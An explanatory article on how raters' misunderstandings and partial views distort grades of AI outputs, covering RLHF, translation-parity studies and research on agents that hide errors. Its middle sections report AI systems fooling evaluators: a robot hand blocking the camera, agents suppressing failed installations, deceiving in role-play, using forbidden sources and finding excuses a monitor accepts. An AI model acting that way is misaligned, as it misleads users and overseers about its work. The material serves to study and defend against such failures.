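# How rater misunderstandings of the task or facts affect grades of AI outputs

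## What raters grade and how they can misunderstand it

AI developers rely on grades from raters, who read an answer, watch a video or run a program that an AI has produced and record a judgement of it. A rater can be a contractor, a specialist, an ordinary user clicking a thumbs-up, or another AI model. When the rater is a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers call it an LLM judge. Human raters come from many parts of the labour market. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a freelance journalist who checks AI-generated videos for surreal-looking errors, and a graduate in Canada who spent months looking for entry-level media work before joining xAI as a trainer for its chatbot, Grok.

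A grade can be a score (say, 1 to 5), a verdict such as correct or incorrect, or a choice between two outputs. The form affects which errors a grade reveals. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, marked outputs yes or no for ten types of error. A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less, so anyone who looked only at the overall scores would have missed many of the factual errors.

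Developers use grades to compare models and to train them. A bad grade misleads readers when it is used in a comparison and changes the model when it is used in training.

### How grades train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human grades favour. It has three stages. First, the model writes two replies to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one, and this is repeated many thousands of times. Next, the developer trains a separate reward model on those choices. The reward model gives a numerical score to a reply to a given prompt, and training adjusts it until the replies that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. Finally, the original model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The method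 is attractive because no human has to look at these new replies, so a limited number of human choices can guide training on any number of prompts, but mistakes in those choices affect the training just as widely.

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how raters choose. The standard one is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(value of A − value of B))

Here P is the probability that the rater picks reply A over reply B. Each reply's value is a single number for how good it is. β (beta) is zero or more and sets how closely choices follow the difference in value. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the replies are equally good, the rater picks A half the time. If A is better by 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. When β is 0, the rater picks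 A half the time whatever the values are. Training the reward model means finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula accounts for only one kind of mistake, noise. A rater with a low β often picks the worse reply, but never more than half the time. A rater who misunderstands can pick it more often than that. Suppose that A, which cites a study that does not exist, is worth 1 and B is worth 2. With β at 1, a rater who understood both would pick A 27% of the time. A rater who believed the study was real might value A at 3, and would then pick it 73% of the time. No value of β would produce that result from the true values. A reward model trained on enough such choices will score A higher, and the last stage of RLHF will then push the original model towards inventing studies.

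### Three kinds of misunderstanding

A misunderstanding is a false belief about the task, its context or the facts that changes the grade a rater gives.

Raters can misread the task. For example, if a user asks for a eulogy of under 200 words, a rater who believes the job is to pick the more thorough response may prefer a 600-word reply.

Raters can misgrade an output when they lack context. If a user mentions a nut allergy early in a conversation and later asks for a cake recipe, a rater who sees only the last message can mark the reply down for leaving out the almonds. A camera view can also hide context, as when raters approved of a robot hand that only seemed to hold a ball.

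A rater can also believe something false about the world. For example, a rater who grew up hearing that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon might mark an answer incorrect for correctly saying that it isn't.

Here, a rater's "informed grade" means the grade they would give if they understood the task and knew the relevant facts. Only the rater's beliefs change, not their values or tastes, so two raters can have different informed grades for the same output without either being wrong. Nobody can observe an informed grade directly. Researchers approximate it by giving raters more information and checking whether their grades change, or by bringing in people who know more. The second method is rougher because experts may also want different things from an answer.

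In principle, this makes it possible to tell a misunderstanding from a difference in values or taste by giving the rater the missing information and seeing whether the grade changes. If the eulogy rater learns of the word limit and switches to the short eulogy, the first grade rested on a misunderstanding. If a rater knows every relevant fact about a reply on assisted dying and still marks it down for giving too much weight to personal choice, that is a difference in values. A preference for paragraphs over bullet points is a matter of taste, which more facts won't change either.

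It is hard to tell from grades alone whether raters hold different values or have understood the instructions differently. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", a word in many rating instructions. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third something the user can act on. They will disagree about replies, and a developer could easily mistake this for a difference in values. Building models that adapt to different people makes sense when raters' values differ, but the developer should fix the instructions if raters have only understood them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that adding a definition would be enough, because definitions also use abstract words.

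Carelessness is easier to catch, because careless raters contradict themselves. In PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning and found scores at least 15 points apart in about 20% of them. About 27% of the raters they examined gave such inconsistent scores at least once. But this kind of check finds only inconsistent grades, so it will miss a rater who believes the Great Wall is visible from space and marks the correct answer wrong every time.

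Raters can also sabotage the grading. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, a contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted to either choosing at random or picking the worst output on purpose. A rater who deliberately picks the worst output has understood the outputs well enough to rank them.

### Slips that cancel and errors that do not

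Developers often deal with unreliable raters by hiring more of them. Whether that helps depends on how the raters' mistakes are related.

Suppose every rater's informed grade for an essay is 4 out of 10, but each rater independently misses it by about 2 points, some too high and some too low. The average of 100 raters typically misses by only 2/√100, or 0.2 points. Now suppose the essay includes a made-up statistic that all 100 raters believe and that raises each one's grade by 3 points. The average is now near 7, with the same typical variation of 0.2 points. Hiring another 900 raters would reduce that variation, but the average would stay near 7. In general, the average squared error of the raters' mean grade is b² + s²/n, where b is the error they share, s is the typical size of their independent errors, and n is the number of raters. Adding raters shrinks only the second term.

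When raters each accept or reject an answer and the majority decides, adding raters can make the grade less accurate if they share an error. For example, each rater might have a 30% chance of accepting one wrong answer through an independent mistake, while another wrong answer repeats a popular myth that 70% of potential raters believe.

| Number of raters | Majority accepts the wrong answer, 30% private slips | Majority accepts the wrong answer, 70% believe the myth |
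|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% |

A shared error is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction, so averaging their grades does not remove it. Hosking and colleagues produced such an error in an experiment. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and then marked 300 examples for each error type themselves as a stand-in for the truth. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors, missing more when the text was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. Compared with answers written under no such instruction, the crowdworkers saw more factual errors in the cautious answers, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers concede that they were not strictly unbiased markers. Inattention is unlikely to explain the pattern, because in an earlier round with a similar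 set-up, the researchers slipped in replies that belonged to a different prompt, and raters correctly scored these lower more than 97% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that this error affects models trained on human preferences. Of the models that Hosking and colleagues compared, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality. The evidence is weak because Llama 2 is only one model and differed from the others in other ways, but RLHF should make models more assertive if raters mistake confidence for accuracy.

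Replacing people with LLM judges may not help, because eleven copies of one model are far from independent raters. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues more broadly that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones, because the systems share training data, training methods and sometimes the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### The conditions raters work in

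How much misunderstanding gets into real grades depends partly on what employers ask of raters. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal guidance for contractors who graded Google's Gemini models through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays the report, contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. The new guidance read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to grade the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise in the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt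 to someone better.

Google told Engadget that raters also judge style and format, which a layperson can do for a medical answer as well as a doctor can. It added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and are a helpful data point "when taken in aggregate". The first point is fair but limited. Aggregating ratings averages out independent errors but not shared ones, and non-specialists reading a confident, wrong answer about drug doses are likely to make the same error. The old rule didn't fully prevent this either, because it only worked when raters recognized that they didn't know enough to judge an answer, and people with false beliefs usually don't recognize this.

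*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, write a summary of what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Writing the summary is useful because it records how the rater understood the task, so a colleague could spot a misreading, but it is still a stranger's guess at what the user meant. Contractors sometimes also get a summary of the user's "memories", with an overview of earlier requests and perhaps where the user lives. OpenAI runs the conversations through a filter that removes personal details, and acknowledges that the filter can remove too much. The filter protects users, but it may also remove the detail that explains why a reply was good.

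Some of OpenAI's projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. Cox found that the rules forbid them to use AI for the work, so a contractor who faces an unfamiliar subject can't openly ask a chatbot about it. Several have lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor said people used it "all the time". When they do, a grade recorded as human is partly a model's, and raters who rely on the same chatbot will tend to share its errors.

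### Informed oversight

Rules about skipping and context assume that somebody could supply the knowledge the rater lacks. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a harder case, which he called the informed oversight problem, in which the system being graded has that knowledge and the rater can't easily get it. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the example of a system trained to write novels that get high grades from a human. The system might copy an existing novel and reword it by some simple scheme. A reader with both books would see the copying at once, but the rater has only the new one and doesn't know which other book to look for.

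Christiano argued that a rater needs more than to be cleverer than the system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. The rater in the example may be far more intelligent than the novel-writing system and still not know where the text came from. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) concludes that training a system by rewarding high grades gets good stories only if the human understands the system's actions well enough to grade them correctly.

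Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report along with its work. For a novel, the report could list the books it borrows from, which would expose plagiarism. The developer would need to reward the report's informativeness separately from the novel's quality, so that the report is as informative as possible even when it lowers the novel's grade. But someone has to grade the report too, and the same doubt applies to that grade. Taylor et al. add that nobody knows what form such a report should take in general. A list of literary sources, for example, would not help catch a system that hides coded messages in its pictures of cats.

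## A robot hand that seemed to hold a ball: raters who see only part

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team used an early version of RLHF to train simulated robots from human choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a rater watched two short clips of a robot and picked the one closer to the goal. The training algorithm then chose new pairs where it was most uncertain about which clip was better. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 pieces of feedback, which took the rater less than an hour. A backflip suits the method because it is hard to specify in code, but anyone watching can tell whether it happened.

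Another robot had to grasp a ball. It put its hand between the camera and the ball, so it appeared on video to be holding the ball. Raters mistook this for a grasp, and training made the robot do it more. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a collection of cases where AI systems satisfied a goal as literally specified but not as intended, wrote that the robot "learned to fool the human evaluator". The robot didn't need to plan to fool anyone, because robots in this set-up start by moving at random. A hand only has to drift in front of the ball once or twice and win the rater's approval for training to reinforce the movement.

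The raters wanted what the researchers wanted, and would have graded differently if they had seen the hand from the side. They all made the same mistake because the hand seemed to grasp the ball to anyone watching through that camera. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters judge depth. This case was easy to fix because the researchers knew what the raters were missing and could draw it in.

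### Grading what probably happened

Raters now often grade AI systems without seeing most of the work those systems do. A chatbot might read ten web pages and show the user one paragraph. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF does under partial observation, when part of the AI's behaviour or its results is hidden from the rater.

Call everything that happens during a task a run, s. Its return, G(s), is how good the run really was by the rater's own standards, so it corresponds to the rater's informed grade. The rater sees only an observation, O(s), such as a log file or a video. Several different runs can produce the same observation, so the rater has to form a belief about which one took place. In the model this belief is a set of probabilities, B(s′ | O(s)), one for each run s′ that the rater thinks might lie behind the observation.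 The rater then grades the average value of those runs, weighted by the probabilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

This is the observed return. When the rater compares two runs, the usual choice formula applies, with observed returns in place of the true values. A developer who assumes that raters saw everything and fits a reward model to enough of these choices will recover G_obs instead of G (give or take a constant, which doesn't affect which run scores higher).

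The rater can be wrong about a run in two directions. The overestimation error is how far the observed return lies above the true one, and is zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is how far it lies below:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

An AI system's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A policy's true performance, J, and its observed performance, J_obs, are both averages over the runs it produces. Developers want a high J, but training on these grades raises J_obs.

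### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI installs software on a user's computer and the rater reads the log. The AI can run the installation normally, so that a failure prints an error message, or it can add a short instruction that discards error messages.

A simplified version, with made-up numbers that are not from the paper, shows how the incentive arises. Say a successful installation is worth +6, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, because the user would rather know. A clean log can mean either a success or a hidden failure. If the rater gives probability p to success, a clean log earns

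6p − 6(1 − p) = 12p − 6

A visible failure earns −5, so a hidden failure gets the better grade whenever 12p − 6 > −5, or p > 1/12. Hiding a failure therefore lowers the grade only if the rater believes that more than eleven in twelve clean logs conceal one.

Suppose that half of all installations succeed and that the rater sets p at 75%, so a clean log earns 3.

| Policy | True performance (J) | Observed performance (J_obs) | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
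|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hide errors | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Showing errors is better for the user, and hiding them gets much better grades.

Making the rater more suspicious helps surprisingly little here. A rater who has worked out that the AI hides every failure would set p at 50%, the correct value for that AI. A clean log would then get a grade of 0, still better than the −5 for a visible failure. To remove the incentive to hide failures, the rater would have to be suspicious enough to grade clean logs below visible failures. Every honest success would then get that low grade too, because its log looks the same as that of a hidden failure.

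J_obs differs from J because the rater believes the same thing about a clean log whichever policy produced it. Lang and colleagues prove that the two would be equal if the rater knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly. In the example, a rater who knew that the AI never hid errors would give its clean logs the full 6. But a rater who knew the policy that well would have little need to read the log, and the researchers call the assumption unrealistic.

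In the paper's own version, the AI installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. A successful CUDA installation leaves a line in the log, so if the line is missing, the AI either skipped CUDA or hid a failure. Skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden one −(5 + r), where r is how much the user minds the hiding. If the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability p_H, a log without the line gets a grade of −p_H(5 + r), which is better than the grade for a visible failure when p_H is below 5/(5 + r). With r at 1, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that the AI hid a failure to remove the incentive to hide it. In this version, suspicion doesn't lower the grades of honest successes, because they leave the line in the log, but it does lower the grade of an AI that had good reason to skip CUDA.

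### Why at least one failure has to appear

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour, neither of which requires the AI to intend anything. Both are defined relative to a reference policy, which is normally the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its grades from raters (J_obs) are both higher than the reference's. Hiding errors in the table is an example. A policy shows overjustification if raters underrate it less on average than they underrate the reference, but it does worse work (a lower J). The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, which informs the advisor but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

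Their theorem is that when RLHF on partial observations settles on a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. On any single run, at least one of the two errors is zero and the other is the whole gap between the grade and the truth. So, averaged over a policy's runs,

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up too, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. In the table, the right-hand side goes from −1.5 to 3, and the whole increase comes from overestimation.

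The theorem assumes that the same run always produces the same observation, that raters choose according to the formula and make unlimited comparisons, and that the developer treats their choices as if the raters had seen everything. It also assumes that no policy both looks best and is truly best. If one policy is best in both senses, partial observation may do no harm. The theorem doesn't quantify the harm, which could be tiny. It also applies to direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF that trains on choices without a separate reward model.

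Sometimes no way of grading based on what the rater can see will make an AI aim for excellent work. Lang and colleagues give a small abstract example, which can be put in everyday terms. An AI can do a poor, decent or excellent job. Decent and excellent work look the same to the rater, and attempts at excellent work occasionally turn out poor. If the rater prefers the look of good work, training leads the AI to do decent work, because it has that look every time, and if the rater prefers the look of poor work, training leads the AI to do poor work.

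### Paying to look good

Overjustification arises when raters underrate good work and the AI can correct them by making the result worse for the user. In Lang and colleagues' example, the AI has already installed the programming language Python and can now add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful installation normally prints nothing, so a lack of output can mean that NumPy is installed or that the AI never tried to install it. The AI can also turn on verbose logging, which shows that the installation succeeded but produces a long printout that the user doesn't want.

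In the paper's set-up, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with the long printout 4, a failure −1 and skipping 0. With a 50% chance of success, the quiet attempt is truly best, averaging 2, compared with 1.5 for an attempt with the long printout.

A distrustful rater who sees no output might think there is only a 10% chance that NumPy is installed. Silence then earns 0.5, and the quiet attempt, which fails visibly half the time, averages −0.25. Verbose logging still averages 1.5, so training selects it. The user gets unwanted log output because the rater would not otherwise have recognized the AI's good work.

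A trusting rater causes a different failure. At 90% trust, the rater gives silence 4.5, and the AI can get that every time by doing nothing, so training selects skipping. The switch from verbose logging to skipping happens at 30% trust. Training never selects the quiet attempt at any level of trust, because skipping produces the same silence without the risk of a visible error. Teaching this rater to be more trusting or more sceptical would only change which mistake the AI learns.

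Trying to look good can do more harm than producing a long printout. Lang and colleagues also consider a CUDA installation with only a 10% chance of success. The AI should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would grade that at −4.4. Training therefore selects an open attempt at CUDA, mainly because it gives the rater no hidden failure to suspect, even though the attempt will probably fail and is worth −2.5 on average.

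### Testing the theory on a simulated rater

To check their results, Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated rater's choices in four settings, two for CUDA and two for NumPy. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, with deceptive inflation in two and overjustification in three (one setting had both). All ten training runs in each setting gave the same policy. The researchers then varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties. The AI's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted in the CUDA example, and with four exceptions in the NumPy example.

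The researchers also gave the learning algorithm a belief model, an explicit description of what the rater takes each log to mean, so that it could infer the rater's values from mistaken grades. With this model, the algorithm found the best policy in three of the four settings, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. It failed in the fourth, a CUDA setting, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI was suppressing errors. The rater's choices determine only the average value of those two outcomes, so the reward model can score success with suppressed errors far too highly.

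These experiments confirm the mathematics but aren't evidence about people, since the simulated rater is designed to follow the theorem's assumptions. The researchers acknowledge that real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, but argue that the model is if anything optimistic, because real raters also make other mistakes. That seems right for the general warning, but the exact thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates of how suspicious a contractor needs to be. The model also doesn't separately cover raters who have the whole record but lack time to read it.

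### Judges that read only the reply

Like the raters who watched the robot hand, LLM judges can see only part of what they grade. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, but developers often give the judge only the user's request and the agent's final message. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists problems that grading by outcome can miss, including agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount and agents that found the answers to security exercises in online blogs.

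Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured the effect in a simulated customer-support desk. He started with correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of his six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. Looking only at the share of faults it caught would have given it credit for guessing.

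When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. The instruction also mattered, because when the model was given every step but asked only about the reply, it did clearly better than chance but missed some of the faults. Even when told to check each step, the model seldom flagged invented promises in the agent's reply, although it was given the reply. A smaller model that was also given every step flagged every correct run as faulty. A judge needs access to the whole run to catch hidden faults, but it can still grade badly with that access.

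### Training a monitor to read the whole run

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tried to remove the incentive to exploit a partial view during training. They define a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J, the average amount by which its grades exceed its true performance. A worse policy can outscore a better one only if its evaluation error is larger by at least the difference in their true performance. In the installation table, hiding errors loses 0.5 in true performance but gains 4.5 in evaluation error, so its grade is higher by 4. Li and colleagues propose penalizing the agent by more than the gain in evaluation error.

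They add two models to the training. A monitor reads the full run and, if it finds deception, writes an accusation that names the behaviour, quotes the evidence and explains the connection. A verifier first uses simple text matching to confirm that the quotes appear in the record, then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. A confirmed accusation earns the monitor a reward and the agent a penalty. The monitor is penalized for false accusations and for missing real deception. It keeps training alongside the agent, but faster, so that it can adapt when the agent finds new ways to evade it.

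Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, any stable outcome of this game has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. An imperfect verifier also works if its error is less than half the reward for a correct accusation and the penalty still outweighs the gain from deceiving. In their tests, the measured error ranged from 0.18 to 0.49 of that reward, so one version was barely below the limit of 0.5.

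They tested three small models on three tasks. In role-play, the agent had a hidden mistake or a bad motive and could admit or conceal it when a user asked. In question answering, it could use a forbidden source that contained the correct answers. In online shopping, it had access to two restricted tools that made the job easier. In the table, an honest success means completing the task without the forbidden help.

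| Model and training | Deception in role-play | Forbidden source used | Honest success, questions | Honest success, shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, task reward only | 93.4% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, trained monitor | 6.3% | 0.0% | 38.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, task reward only | 76.7% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained monitor | 9.4% | 0.0% | 46.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, task reward only | 30.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
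| Qwen3-8B, trained monitor | 7.2% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

Before training on the task reward alone, none of the three models used the forbidden source on more than 1% of questions. Afterward, all three used it almost every time. One would expect this from Lang and colleagues' theory. The role-play results are less clear-cut. Li and colleagues write that this training drives deception to nearly 100% on all tasks, but Qwen3-8B's deception rate in role-play fell from 69.0% to 30.9%.

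Honesty also lowered the role-play grades. With the trained monitor, Gemma's average score from the reward model was −0.15, compared with 1.80 for the version that deceived 93% of the time, so a developer who looked only at that score would have picked the deceptive version.

A monitor that doesn't learn is much less dependable. Without monitor training, Qwen3-8B deceived in 96.6% of role-plays, though it did nearly as well as the full method at shopping. Under another fixed monitor, deception fell and then rose again as agents found excuses the monitor accepted, such as admitting a deliberate wrong but presenting it as an accident. When Li and colleagues removed the simple text matching, the verifier approved about half of the unsound accusations and the agent went back to using the forbidden source. A monitor with 3 billion parameters kept the 8-billion-parameter agent as honest as a larger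 monitor did. Developers will need results like this to supervise agents more capable than their monitors.

The tests favoured the method in that the researchers supplied the forbidden tools themselves, and every use of one appeared in the record that the monitor read. Role-play was harder to score, and there they relied on another LLM judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, which agreed with human labels on 93.3% of 480 samples. The monitor can detect only what the record contains, so if the record of the robot hand had been the video from that single camera, a monitor would have had no better evidence than the raters did.

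## Translations judged sentence by sentence: raters without the surrounding text

Until about 2019, people who graded machine translations usually saw one sentence at a time, in random order, even when the sentences came from news articles. This was cheaper than grading whole articles, and it seemed fair because the translation systems also worked on one sentence at a time. But it hid mistakes that a reader notices only by comparing one sentence with another. In 2018, this method contributed to a claim that a machine could translate as well as professionals. Two other groups challenged the claim within months.

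### Microsoft's claim of human parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their new system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They tested it on 2,001 sentences from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a competition between translation systems.

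Bilingual crowdworkers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Fifteen raters took part in each round, and each translation received three scores. To catch careless raters, the researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and excluded anyone who failed to mark them down. They also adjusted for raters who scored everything high or everything low.

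Microsoft's top-ranked system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human and machine scores. This is a weaker standard than equal quality, because a real difference can go undetected if there are too few grades or if raters can't see it. In three further rounds on other sentences, the professional translation averaged 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than the same system, but the difference was not significant in any single round. The researchers cautioned that their result might not carry over to other languages or subjects, and released their translations and ratings so that others could check the claim.

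### The same translations as whole articles

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave the same human and machine translations to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience. Each rater compared the two versions of 50 whole articles and of 104 single sentences, and could call a tie. Four raters saw the Chinese text and chose the translation that expressed its meaning more adequately. Four others saw only the translations and chose the better English.

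| Question and text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Better English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Better English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Like Microsoft's crowdworkers, the professionals had no significant preference when they judged the meaning of single sentences. But when they saw whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation.

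Raters who see only one sentence can miss mistakes that the surrounding text would reveal. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an article about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter. The machine translation refers to "Zhang Binbin and his family". The Chinese sentence has a word for family but no pronoun, so even a rater with perfect Chinese has no reason to object to "his". Later in the passage, the translation uses "their hard work" and "their parents" for the same person, and anyone who reads that far can see that something is wrong. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk found similar problems in articles where raters had been split over the single sentences but strongly preferred the human translation of the whole. In one, the machine had translated the name of a phone app in three different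 ways.

Carelessness doesn't explain these results, because raters missed only 6 of the 168 translations whose words the researchers had scrambled, each time by calling a tie. The size of the shift is less certain. Two of the four raters who judged meaning had already seen some of the single sentences in their articles, so the researchers discarded those two raters' sentence grades but kept their article grades. The other two chose the machine translation for 50% of sentences and 36% of articles, which is close to the overall result. But one went from 42% to 20%, and the other only from 57% to 52%.

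Seeing the original Chinese may also have misled some raters. Those who saw only the English preferred the human translation even when judging single sentences, while those who also saw the Chinese did not. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suggest this is because most of the bilingual raters were native Chinese speakers, to whom the machine's more literal English may have seemed better than it was.

In the 2020 follow-up, Läubli and colleagues repeated the test with a second human translation, which the translation company had edited heavily to make it read well. It left out more of the original content. Raters judging meaning preferred it to the machine translation by 12 percentage points when they saw single sentences and by 9 when they saw whole articles, so context didn't increase its lead. Whether context favours the human translator therefore depends on the mistakes in each translation.

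WMT's own 2019 evaluation of English-to-Czech translation provides larger-scale evidence. Läubli and colleagues report that the human translation led one machine system by 11–22% on a standardized scale when raters scored segments separately. The lead was 24% when raters scored segments but could see the rest of the document, and 39% when they scored whole documents. The same system had beaten the human translation a year earlier, under the old rules.

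### Where the Chinese text came from

The Microsoft result had another problem besides missing context. Half of the Chinese test sentences were translations from English, commissioned by WMT's organizers. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it should be easier for a machine to translate.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 503 sentences from 49 articles. Five raters ranked the professional translation, Microsoft's and one from Google Translate. They worked through each article in order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after the one they were grading. The rankings were converted into scores with TrueSkill, a statistical method that scores a translation higher the more reliably it beats the others. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant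 difference. On text originally written in English, Microsoft's scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings. When they analysed the sentences originally written in Chinese separately, the human translation had a statistically significant lead of about 5 points out of 100. The crowdworkers had rated even these sentences without context, so part of the parity result came from the choice of test sentences rather than from rater misunderstanding.

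Toral and colleagues also compared the two professional translators among their five raters with the other three, who were bilingual language-technology researchers with no translation qualifications. On the text originally written in Chinese, the human translation led Microsoft's by 1.05 among the professionals and by 0.38 among the researchers, where the difference was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both figures are low, and with so few raters the difference could reflect individuals as much as training.

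Both professionals ranked one human translation, "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design", below the machine's version, so they weren't simply favoring human translators. One of the three non-professionals considered the two versions equally good.

### Professionals and crowdworkers with the same view

In WMT's 2020 evaluation, crowdworkers ranked one professional Chinese-to-English translation last of nine. Professional translators graded it again for *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), and it came second of ten, behind only another human translation that the crowdworkers hadn't graded.

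The professionals could see the whole document and had to mark each error. A major error usually counted as 5 points, a minor one as 1, and a passage too garbled to analyse as 25. Three of a pool of six professionals graded each segment. From Chinese into English, the two human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62 error points per segment, and the best machine translation averaged 5.03. From English into German, the two standard human translations averaged 0.75 and 0.91, and the best machine translation averaged 2.02. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers' ranking was negatively correlated with the professionals'.

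Expertise can't explain all of this difference. The WMT crowdworkers compared each translation with an English reference, without seeing the Chinese, and gave an overall score without marking errors. Freitag and colleagues also ran a more closely matched comparison, in which crowdworkers and a separate pool of professionals used the same scale from 0 to 6 and could scroll through the same documents in both languages. The table shows the averaged results.

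| Translations | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, two standard human translations | 5.26 | 5.03 |
| English to German, seven machine translations | 5.00 | 3.68 |
| Chinese to English, two human translations | 5.06 | 4.32 |
| Chinese to English, eight machine translations | 5.01 | 3.98 |

Crowdworkers scored machine translations into German 1.3 points higher than professionals did, but scored human translations only 0.2 points higher. General leniency would have raised both by a similar amount. If the professionals' scores are close to the informed grades, the crowdworkers shared an error that favoured the machine translations.

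Most of what the professionals objected to was inaccuracy, which a crowdworker who knew both languages well enough would presumably care about too, even if professionals and ordinary readers might want different things from a translation. In the detailed error marking, accuracy errors such as mistranslated words accounted for 62% of the error points for machine translations into German and 70% for those into English.

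Taste and misunderstanding are harder to separate in the ratings of a third German translation, for which Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to paraphrase an existing human translation as freely as possible. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but crowdworkers using the same scale ranked it fifth of ten. The researchers think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check. A rater who mistakes a free translation for an inaccurate one has misunderstood it, but some raters may simply like literal translations.

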